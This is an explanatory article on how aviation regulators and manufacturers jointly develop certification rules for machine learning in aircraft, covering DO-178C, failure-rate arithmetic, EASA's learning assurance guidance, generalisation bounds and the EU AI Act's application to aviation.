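# Co-development of AI certification rules by regulators and the firms they regulate

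## How aircraft software is approved, and why machine learning does not fit

Co-development of certification rules means that a regulator and the firms it regulates jointly draft the technical content of rules, guidance or standards, while the regulator keeps the legal power to adopt them. Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States now work this way on machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. The manufacturers have knowledge that the authorities need, but they also have a reason to prefer lighter rules because they will have to meet them. The authorities already depended on manufacturers' knowledge before machine learning because of the way they approve ordinary aircraft software.

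### Law, means of compliance and standard

In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees the design, production and airworthiness of civil aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the European Union. A manufacturer with a new model needs a type certificate, which is the authority's finding that the design meets the safety rules. Part 21 of the US aviation regulations governs the procedure (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). Large transport aeroplanes must also meet the airworthiness standards in Part 25, and EASA's counterpart to Part 25 is CS-25.

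The central provision for onboard systems is section 25.1309 of the US rules, which requires manufacturers to design systems so that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and cannot result from a single failure. Hazardous failure conditions must be "extremely remote" and major ones "remote". The section specifies these outcomes, and the next layer down covers how a manufacturer might prove that a computer program achieves them.

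That layer consists of means of compliance, which are methods the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a legal requirement. The FAA publishes its methods in advisory circulars and EASA in documents called Acceptable Means of Compliance, neither of which is law. The FAA's circular on software, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), offers "an acceptable means, but not the only means", though a firm that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), has nearly the same wording and states that an alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the product in question.

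Both documents point to a third layer, the industry standard. For software this is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C a month later. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls it the classic case of a jointly written standard, one that an international committee drafted and each authority then recognised through its own guidance. Related standards cover the development of whole systems (ARP4754), safety assessment (ARP4761) and electronic hardware (DO-254).

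DO-178C is not legally binding, but a firm that departs from it has to persuade the authority, for each product, that its own method is as good. A firm that follows it knows in advance what evidence the authority will accept. Much of what software engineers at an aircraft manufacturer do to satisfy the law therefore comes from standards that legislators did not write.

### Failure rates and assurance levels

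The worse a failure could be, the more evidence a manufacturer must produce. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on section 25.1309, defines five classes of severity and gives a range of acceptable probabilities for four of them. DO-178C has five software levels, A to E, that correspond to these classes (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). Engineers call the software levels development assurance levels, or DALs.

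| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
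| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | about 10⁻³, with no calculation necessary | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

An FAA appendix traces the one-in-a-billion figure to the 1960s, when the British authority was preparing to certify Concorde. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. Analysing every hazard against a shared limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the values because aeroplanes designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service, but it warns against relying on them too heavily. They apply only to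 "statistically controllable" hazards, and a design that meets the number still fails the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Failure rates like these are hard to apply to software. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out, but a fault in a program is there from the first day and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. For software, the severity of a failure therefore sets the assurance level, which determines how rigorous development must be, and nobody has to calculate a failure rate for the code.

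The level depends on what the software is for, regardless of the technology inside. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that reads airport signs through a camera on the aircraft's nose. If the network only shows the signs to pilots who are already looking out of the window, a failure is minor and Level D is enough. If it triggers a warning or the brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding line without clearance, it needs Level C. If the aircraft taxis itself and relies on the signs to stay off an active runway, the level rises to B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

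### Why testing is not enough

It would be simpler to run the software for long enough and count the failures. The arithmetic rules this out for the most critical functions. Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). A tester who has seen no failures in n hours wants the highest rate that remains plausible, and by the usual convention this is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

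e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running day and night. The 10⁻⁷ limit for hazardous failures takes 30 million hours. Only the 10⁻⁵ limit for major failures is feasible to test, at 300,000 hours, or about four months on a hundred machines.

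*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion using a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the software on test, or 114 years with ten thousand copies. The paper also considers whether testers could do better by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For six experimental programs, the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. All these estimates assume that the test inputs resemble those of real flight, which is hard to guarantee for rare and dangerous situations.

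According to the FAA, exhaustive testing and direct inspection may still be enough for simple systems. Complex systems have too many possible states to test, or states that nobody can list, so the manufacturer may instead use development assurance, which relies on a judgement about how the system was developed. Development assurance is planned and systematic work to show, "to an adequate level of confidence", that the manufacturer has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

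DO-178C fills in the method with objectives, activities that meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that the firm must keep. Verification alone accounts for 43 objectives, and fewer of them apply at the lower levels. Two ideas do much of the work:

- **Traceability.** Engineers write down what the software must do, refine this into detailed low-level requirements, and link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. The links run in both directions, so that a reviewer can find code with no requirement behind it as well as requirements with no code.
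- **Structural coverage.** Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the program those tests exercised. Full statement coverage, the simplest measure, means that every statement ran at least once. Code that stayed idle points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody intended.

Rules of this kind put the manufacturer in a strong position. The evidence is its own plans, reviews, trace links and test records, and its engineers know best which of these catch real errors. Under the FAA's software circular, the firm submits a small set of documents and makes the rest available on request. To write good rules about process, an authority has to learn how the process works, and the people who run it work for the firms.

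### Where learned models break the process

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic governed by many numerical values, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. No engineer chooses the individual weights, so each step of the process that DO-178C describes is hard to apply.

In a conventional project, a requirement that a warning sound when cabin pressure falls below a set value leads to a few lines of code that compare two numbers. Nobody can specify how to recognise a sign in fog that precisely. The specification is implicit in the training examples, so Dmitriev and colleagues treat the dataset itself as a set of software requirements. For their sign reader, they specified images from three American airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, at distances of 10 to 16 metres. A dataset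 can be checked against these requirements, but they do not settle what the network should do with a half-covered sign or a sign at another airport. The network will still produce some output in those cases.

Machine learning also fails on traceability. A reviewer can point to a line in a conventional program and name the requirement it serves. Dmitriev and colleagues argue in their 2022 analysis that this is practically impossible with weights, because an automatic procedure produces the values and they mean nothing individually to a human reader. They also argue that classing the weights as settings, which DO-178C lets developers keep in separate data files, does not avoid the difficulty. The developer must still verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which for a large network is the original problem.

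Structural coverage fails in a way that is harder to notice, because a network passes the test. The code that runs a network is short, essentially loops of multiplication and addition with few branches, so almost any input executes all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage, and Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point. The manufacturer can thus report a perfect score that reveals almost nothing about the network, because the differences between a good network and a dangerous one are in the weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn that a network's behaviour can change subtly when firms move it from the powerful computers used for training to small avionics units.

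The industry set out these problems in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), which SAE International published as AIR6988 and EUROCAE as ER-022. The 61-page document, written by a joint committee of manufacturers, authorities and universities, compares existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way developers build machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary lists concerns beyond traceability. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which the usual methods are poor at predicting or detecting. Designers and pilots may be unable to interpret what the model does. A component whose performance is probabilistic also has to work alongside systems designed on the assumption of fixed responses. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides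 the committee showed to the FAA, sums up the problem as a contrast between engineering from knowledge, by humans for humans, and engineering from data.

There is little reason to doubt this diagnosis, even though manufacturers contributed to it and would gain from a new standard that lets them certify such products. Both EASA and the FAA have endorsed the concerns, and anyone can confirm the point about coverage by looking at a neural network's code.

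Machine learning comes closer to fitting the rules for less critical software. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a neural network can meet all the DO-178C objectives for Level D, provided that training ends before the aircraft flies and that the software team receives the finished network as a design to implement. The network then counts as low-level requirements, and the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D. This reading of the standard is legitimate, but it works because Level D requires little, and it does not make the network easier to understand.

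For Level C, the same research group added a second network to its sign reader. Different people built the two networks, using different architectures, different programming languages and images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the networks' answers and suppresses the output when they disagree, so each network needs to meet only Level D. The scheme depends on the two networks not making the same mistake at the same time. Butler and Finelli had already argued that, for separately written programs, no feasible experiment can establish such independence at the extreme reliabilities that critical functions need. Their objection is weaker at Level C, because testers could in principle check the associated failure rate. They could not do so at Levels A and B, where the traceability and coverage objectives apply in full.

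EASA proposes "learning assurance", which extends the planned evidence to the data and the training. The committee behind the Statement of Concerns is drafting a similar standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, which EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed as still under development. The first issue of the standard goes no higher than Level C.

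## Writing rules together, delegating checks and self-regulation: how they differ

When manufacturers and authorities draft a document such as ED-324 / ARP6983 together, they share one part of the work of regulation and leave the other parts where they were. Certification involves four powers:

1. Setting the acceptable level of risk, such as the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures.
2. Writing the technical method, meaning the tests, analyses and records that count as proof. For software, most of this is in DO-178C.
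3. Finding that a particular product complies. Somebody examines the evidence for that product and signs for it.
4. Enforcing the rules, for example by refusing a certificate, withdrawing one or fining a firm.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) similarly divides regulation into legislative, executive and judicial functions, and points out that a government can hand over one without the others. For instance, a firm might write its own rules while the state inspects and punishes. The book's legislative function covers both the level of risk and the technical method. Separating the two helps in aviation, where the authority sets the level of risk while a committee that includes manufacturers may write the method.

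In co-development, a regulator and the firms it regulates share the power to write the certification method. Staff from both sides work on the text while it can still change, and the regulator remains free to refuse it. The definition does not specify who checks products or who punishes violations.

When a regulator delegates checks, it lets a firm's own staff determine on its behalf that a product complies with existing rules, as the FAA does with Boeing under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Under self-regulation, firms hold all four powers themselves. Some writers use that term more loosely. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, applies it to everything from private arrangements with no legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces.

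### Who holds which power

The table gives the simplest version of each arrangement, and real authorities combine them. "Regulator" includes the legislature whose law the regulator applies.

| Arrangement | Acceptable risk | Technical method | Finding compliance | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Regulator | Regulator drafts; firms and others comment | Regulator | Regulator |
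| Negotiated rulemaking | Regulator, after negotiation in a committee | Committee drafts, with the regulator as a member; regulator adopts | Regulator | Regulator |
| Joint research | Regulator | No rule yet; results may feed a later draft | Regulator | Regulator |
| Adopted consensus standard | Regulator | Committee drafts; regulator adopts | Regulator | Regulator |
| Delegation | Regulator | Regulator adopts, whoever drafted | Firm's staff, on the regulator's behalf | Regulator |
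| Self-regulation | Firm or industry | Firm or industry | Firm or industry | Firm or industry |

In an ordinary public consultation, the regulator writes the draft before firms see it, and firms can then influence the result by commenting. EASA, for example, publishes its drafts as *Notices of Proposed Amendment* and collects comments through an online tool, although it sends some drafts only to selected parties.

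Negotiated rulemaking brings firms in earlier. Congress created the procedure in 1990, and it is now in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code (2017). An agency may set up a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, to represent the interests that a rule would significantly affect. The agency has at least one seat, with the same rights and duties as the other members, and an impartial facilitator chairs the meetings. Consensus means unanimous agreement among the interests unless the committee chooses another definition, so each interest has a veto by default. As far as its legal obligations allow, the agency then bases its proposed rule on the agreed text, and the public can comment as usual. This is a strong form of co-development because the committee can negotiate how strict the rule should be as well as how firms show that they meet it.

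In joint research, an authority and a firm study a technology together and report what they find. Their report may later inform a rule, but the research itself is not co-development.

The case for delegation is that a firm can often inspect itself more thoroughly than the state can. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, where headquarters sent about three inspectors, unannounced, for more than a week twice a year. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. They also warn that firms better able to regulate themselves are "not necessarily more willing" to do it well.

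Several hybrids between self-regulation and full state control have names that are easy to confuse with co-development. Under co-regulation, as Ayres and Braithwaite use the word, an industry association regulates its members and the government oversees the scheme or ratifies its rules. Their example is British financial services, where associations did most of the rule-making and enforcement but the state could rewrite the rules. Industry holds more of the regulatory powers under co-regulation than under co-development.

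Braithwaite proposed another hybrid in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Each firm writes its own rules, and the regulator approves them or sends them back if it finds them too weak. The firm's compliance group then does most of the checking, and the state can punish violations.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, performance-based rules prescribe results, and management-based rules require the firm to plan. American meat and poultry processors, for example, must identify the hazards at each stage of production, set limits at the critical points and monitor them. Government inspectors can read the plan and take samples, but the firm does not need their approval in advance. In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described this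 as shifting policy discretion from the regulator to the firm. DO-178C is somewhat similar, since a committee agreed on the objectives and each manufacturer writes its own plans for meeting them. A large manufacturer can therefore shape the method both in the committee and in its own plans.

### The law on using private standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from private "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to pursue policy objectives that the agencies themselves set. Agencies must also consult these bodies, and must take part in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may use another kind of standard if a consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical, but the agency's head must explain the choice to the Office of Management and Budget,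 the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

That office instructs agencies in *OMB Circular A-119* (2016). To qualify, a standards body must be open to interested parties and balanced, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making". It must also offer due process and appeals, and decide by consensus. Consensus here means general agreement, so the body can go ahead over an objection it has fairly considered, whereas a single interest can block a negotiated rulemaking committee. The circular defines "impractical" broadly, to include inadequate and ineffectual, so an agency can lawfully refuse a standard it considers too weak. Before using any standard, an agency should weigh how much protection the standard gives and whether fees or other barriers keep small firms and public interest groups out of the drafting.

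The circular also reserves to agencies the authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable, so in law industry can help write the method without setting that level.

In practice the two are harder to separate. If an authority could measure a product's failure rate, it could leave the method to industry and compare the rate with its own limit. Nobody can measure that rate for the most critical software, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, so the amount of evidence a standard requires becomes, in effect, the safety level. A committee that decides how many test images are enough for a neural network is also deciding how much risk to accept. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to look harder at standards that rest on less objective judgements than at those that mainly define units or test methods. A standard for machine learning contains much of both. Switching to a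 different kind of rule would not remove the difficulty. Management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer recommend when firms differ and their results are hard to monitor, leaves even more of the method to the firm.

European law mostly permits the use of private standards rather than requiring it. Article 115 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the EU's basic law on civil aviation, requires EASA to draw on the expertise of national authorities. "Whenever necessary", EASA must also involve experts from interested parties or draw on European standardisation bodies. It must publish its documents, consult widely and respond in writing. The article does not establish a general preference for consensus standards or require EASA to justify doing without one.

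EASA's *Management Board Decision 01-2022* (2022) turns this into a procedure. The executive director must allow the widest possible participation, including that of the standing advisory bodies, but may reduce it if, for example, there is good reason to expect no new insight or the advisory bodies agree. Outside experts and firms that help with a text must declare their interests before they contribute, and EASA must disclose their involvement and qualifications. After a consultation, EASA reports who commented and how it took the comments into account. These duties make industry's part in the drafting visible but do not remove conflicts of interest, and the procedure sets no limit on how much of a text outsiders may write.

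The executive director then adopts certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance. EASA can only propose changes to binding law, which it does by sending an "opinion" to the European Commission. Its plan for the machine learning rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, provides for development "by EASA with external support", followed by public consultation. The first proposal appeared in November 2025.

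### Four hard cases

A regulator co-develops a standard when its engineer sits on the standards committee as its representative and the regulator can still decline the standard. An engineer who joins as a private individual brings expertise but not the regulator's participation. In the United States, agency representatives may vote at every stage and chair the committee, but the Office of Management and Budget states in a circular that their participation does not mean the agency endorses the outcome. The agency's freedom to decline may be limited in practice, because the Office also tells agencies not to develop their own standard when a suitable one is likely to be ready in time. An agency that rejects the committee's text at the end may therefore have no alternative ready. An agency can also lawfully adopt a private standard that its staff had no part in drafting, but this is not co-development.

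When a regulator privately agrees on a method with one applicant, the result is co-development on the smallest scale if both sides worked on the text. The FAA records such agreements in a document called an issue paper. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an airline that, before flying a new route, writes its own rules on matters such as approach altitude and survival equipment. The authority ratifies the rules and can punish violations. Ayres and Braithwaite favor such tailored rules because they are simpler and quicker to change, and because a concession to one firm sets no precedent for the rest. They would also encourage public interest groups to comment before the regulator approves the rules. A private agreement lacks that protection, and if the authority offers the same terms to the next applicant, it has set a precedent without consulting anyone but the first applicant.

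When a regulation cites a draft standard, whether the arrangement is co-development depends on which version it cites. If it cites a dated draft, the regulator has adopted that text, and the committee's later changes have no legal effect until the regulator adopts them too. If it cites whatever the committee eventually publishes, the regulator has given away its power to adopt the text, and the arrangement is no longer co-development. American policy follows the first approach. Agencies are supposed to review the standards they cite every three to five years and update the references through rulemaking, but they may keep an older version if they explain why.

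The last case is a firm's internal policy that a regulator copies into law. This is not co-development, because the firm drafted the policy alone, but it becomes so if the regulator's staff rework the text with the firm. Copying resembles enforced self-regulation, except that Braithwaite's scheme binds each firm only to rules it wrote for itself. A copied policy also binds competitors, whose products and costs may be different. If the policy includes a threshold for tolerable risk and the regulator copies it without independent analysis, one firm has in effect set the level of risk for the whole industry.

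### What a failed check can prove

A manufacturer's employee, acting for the regulator, might approve a part that should have failed a well-designed test. The fault is then in the check, and it is not evidence for or against letting firms help write the tests. If the employee applies every test correctly but the tests omit a dangerous condition, the fault is in the rule, and better inspection would not prevent the failure.

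Ayres and Braithwaite also propose different ways to protect internal checking and rule-writing. They would require a firm's compliance director to tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance group, and would make it a crime not to. For rule-writing, they rely on the regulator's power to reject weak rules and on comments from outsiders.

Even so, the same weakness can cause both kinds of failure. An authority with too few specialists will struggle to challenge a clause in a draft and to notice when a firm's staff have wrongly approved something. A firm under pressure to deliver on time has a reason to want both an easier standard and a quicker approval. The danger is greater when one firm helps to write the test and also does the checking, because its checkers may share the assumptions of their colleagues who worked on the draft. In 1992 Ayres and Braithwaite found industries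 where the state enforced privately written rules and others where it oversaw private checking, but no comprehensive scheme that combined the two. A manufacturer that helps to draft a standard and then checks its own aircraft against it under ODA comes close to that combination. An accident therefore counts against joint drafting only if investigators trace it to the text of a rule that firms helped to write, or to a weakness in the authority that would also have affected the drafting.

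## How EASA writes its machine learning guidance with industry

EASA's staff write its guidance on machine learning, and manufacturers supply much of the material: research results, worked examples, methods of proof and comments on drafts. The agency began in October 2018 with an internal task force, which produced a roadmap. The roadmap (EASA, 2020) listed staff competence among the challenges that machine learning would bring. Patrick Ky, then executive director, wrote in the foreword that the work "cannot be done by the Agency in isolation" and that European industry and the member states had to take part.

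| Date | Document | Who contributed besides EASA |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Roadmap 1.0 | Member states; an EU expert group, through its ethics guidelines |
| 2020 and 2021 | CoDANN reports | Daedalean, as co-author |
| December 2021 | Concept Paper, Issue 01 | Commenters in a ten-week consultation, April to June 2021 |
| April 2023 | ForMuLA report | Collins Aerospace, as co-author |
| May 2023 | Roadmap 2.0 | Firms whose early projects led EASA to widen the scope |
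| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Commenters on a February 2023 draft; Daedalean and Boeing, through joint projects |
| 10 November 2025 | NPA 2025-07, the first proposed rules | Public comments until March 2026 |
| 3 June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Public comments until 12 August 2026 |

### Research with firms

Much of the technical content began as joint research between EASA and single firms under innovation partnership contracts. The first partner on neural networks was Daedalean, a Swiss start-up developing a camera system to guide aircraft to a runway. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), introduced the W-shaped development process that EASA later built its guidance around. A second report followed in 2021. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace examined whether formal methods (mathematical proofs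 about what a program can do) could supply part of the evidence for certification. They tested this on a model that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings.

A consortium led by Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary, carried out the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme. In a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said the project studied model generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness.

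EASA used this research directly in its concept papers, in which it tells applicants what it expects to require. EASA staff wrote, reviewed and approved Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Its annex of worked examples includes Daedalean's landing system and an automatic taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing. EASA used such cases to check that firms could achieve its objectives, although it had only partly applied the guidelines to them. EASA sets the objectives, but the paper often leaves open how a firm should meet them, and industry does much of the work of finding out. EASA planned to complete the means of compliance using MLEAP, discussions in certification projects and industry standards such as ED-324 / ARP6983.

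Daedalean helped to design the process by which EASA would judge products like its own. That is a clear conflict of interest, but the process also adds a large amount of work for every applicant, including Daedalean. The start-up gained a route to approval where none had existed, and it would have wanted one even if it was demanding. The more serious risk is that the guidance will not suit uses the partners did not study. EASA tests it on a runway camera and a taxiing aircraft, so it will probably suit image recognition better than other uses, and a firm with no partnership has less chance to point out where it fits badly.

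The concept papers are not binding, and Issue 02 warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But until formal rules exist, EASA can write the papers' objectives into a certification review item, a document that sets out what it expects in one project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has already done so for several aircraft and equipment makers, with the first approvals expected by the end of 2025. Firms that commented on the drafts in 2021 and 2023 were therefore helping to shape requirements that EASA could apply to them well before any new regulation.

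### What a manufacturer has to show

EASA classifies applications by how much authority people keep. Level 0 systems process information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by analysing data or offering advice. Level 2 systems, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, take decisions or act automatically while a person oversees them. Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention in real time. Issue 01 of the guidance covered Level 1, and Issue 02 added Level 2 (EASA, 2024).

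These AI Levels are separate from the development assurance levels, A to E. A Level 1 system that only advises the crew may still need a high assurance level if the crew would follow wrong advice at a dangerous moment. EASA has also warned regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

The central requirement is learning assurance, which EASA defines as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that a firm has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The learned component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise, and be robust. Generalisation is the ability to perform as well on new inputs as on the training data. Robustness means that small disturbances, such as noise in an image, do not disrupt the output.

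Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side in increasing detail, the code is at the bottom, and the tests on the right check each stage against the requirements opposite. EASA adds a second V for the learned component, which turns the drawing into a W. Its main steps, with the codes of some objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, are as follows:

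1. **Define the task and its limits.** The firm states what the component must do and the conditions in which it may operate, known as the operational design domain. For a landing camera, these could include the types of runway, the weather and the distances.
2. **Prepare the data.** The firm collects separate datasets for training, validation and testing. It sets requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and checks the data against them (DM-07 and DM-08).
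3. **Train the model.** Training takes place on the ground, before the model enters service. The firm chooses its performance measures (LM-02) and records the hardware and software it used. If it wants to rely on the training tools as evidence, it has to qualify them (LM-03).
4. **Verify the trained model.** Engineers measure performance on independent data (LM-05) and give a numerical bound on how far it could fall short on new inputs (LM-04).
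5. **Move the model to the aircraft.** The firm converts it to run on avionics hardware and shows that the conversion has not made it worse (LM-06). A later change of hardware means another analysis of which evidence still holds.
6. **Return to the ordinary process.** Engineers integrate the component and test the whole system against its requirements.

The firm must also be able to trace how it produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final training run. This history replaces the links between code and requirements in DO-178C. It helps engineers find the cause of a fault, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images. But they cannot use it to predict what the network will do with an image unlike any they collected, so the safety case depends heavily on the choice of data and on the generalisation test.

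EASA also requires explainability, meaning understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. Engineers and certification staff need enough technical detail to investigate and justify the model's behaviour, while a pilot or air traffic controller needs something usable in the time available, such as a display of the part of an image that most affected the output. The system must also record data so that the firm can monitor safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident. Where nobody can fully understand the model's logic, the firm must add other safety measures for the remaining risk. This concession is sensible, since the alternative would be to ban most neural networks, but it makes certification depend on how the agency judges those measures.

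### The limit on critical uses

EASA initially barred machine learning from the two highest assurance levels. Its guidance, as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, says it will accept only applications whose learned components "do not include IDAL A or B" items. An item development assurance level (IDAL) is assigned to each piece of software or hardware. The initial guidance also covers only offline supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service.

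A firm cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. This rule may restrict Dmitriev and colleagues' scheme, which combined two Level D networks to reach Level C, at least if a firm put both networks inside one machine learning component.

The limit has commercial costs. For now, it rules out fully automatic taxiing that depends on a network, a possible use that EASA was studying with Boeing. This is some evidence that working closely with a firm has not led the agency to approve whatever the firm might sell, but it is limited because industry has not clearly opposed the restriction. The first issue of ED-324 / ARP6983 has the same limit, and no one has an accepted method for the higher levels. A better test will come when a firm believes it has such a method and asks EASA to lift the limit.

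### What a generalisation bound proves

Objective LM-04 calls for a number, and a simple case shows what the number means. Suppose that a firm has finished training a network that finds runways in camera images. The network's true error rate p is the probability that it gets a randomly chosen image wrong. The firm cannot know p, so it tests the network on n independent images and observes an error rate p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two rates differ by ε or more:

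P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The firm picks the largest chance of being wrong that it will accept, called δ, and sets the right-hand side equal to it. Solving for n gives the number of images it needs:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 images. If the network gets 2% of them wrong, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is between 1% and 3%. The formula does not depend on the network's size or how it works, which makes it attractive for a system that nobody can inspect line by line.

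However, a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many images, about 1.84 million. A test of 18,400 images with no errors would allow a tighter claim, since the rule of 3/n would put the error rate below about 1.6 in 10,000. This is still a rate per image, so before comparing it with a limit per flight hour, engineers have to work out how often errors come in runs and whether the rest of the system would catch them.

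The model must also be fixed before the test. If engineers try 100 versions on the same images and keep the best, its score may be partly luck. To make the bound hold for all 100 at once, they must replace 2/δ with 200/δ, which raises the requirement to about 41,500 images. Other bounds use the training data and a measure of the model's complexity instead of a separate test set, but they are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

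A camera that takes ten images a second collects 18,400 in about half an hour, but successive images from one landing are nearly identical. A firm that counted them as separate tests would greatly overstate its evidence. It needs images from many landings, at different airports and in different conditions, for the tests to be independent.

The most serious problem arises when the test images do not represent operations. Suppose that all of them show clear weather and the network gets 1% wrong. The bound then gives an error rate of at most 2%. In service, one image in ten comes from fog, where the network fails 30% of the time. The true rate is

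0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

This is almost twice the supposed maximum. Collecting more clear-weather images would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In general, if d is the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in testing and its probability in operation, the error rate in service can differ from the rate under test conditions by as much as d, so the margin becomes ε + d. In this example d is 0.1, so the margin grows from one percentage point to eleven.

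A larger test reduces ε but not d. Estimating d requires knowing what conditions aircraft will meet in service, including rare ones for which there may be few images. MLEAP's work on representative data addresses this, and EASA recommends monitoring after deployment to detect changes in the data. Neither removes the need for judgement before approval. The firm that collected the images usually knows best what is missing from them, so EASA has to understand the data well enough to challenge the firm's account.

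### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2, including risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Most of the Act's rules do not apply directly to aircraft, because Section B of Annex I lists civil aviation law among the product laws for which only a few of the Act's articles apply.

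Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, by adding a paragraph to each of six articles that let the European Commission make detailed rules. When the Commission makes such rules for AI systems that are safety components, the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*).

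This duty falls on the Commission rather than on manufacturers, whose binding duties will come from the aviation rules that follow. Taking a requirement into account is also weaker than applying it. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission should allow for the technical features of aviation and leave the sector's existing authorities and certification procedures in place. EASA and the firms that advise it therefore have room to decide what a general requirement such as human oversight means in a cockpit.

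The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, but brought forward the application of Article 108 by six days, to 27 July 2026. The Commission must therefore already consider the AI Act's requirements when it makes aviation rules, although Article 108 sets no deadline for making them. The postponement does not suspend EASA's rulemaking, but it may reduce the pressure to finish.

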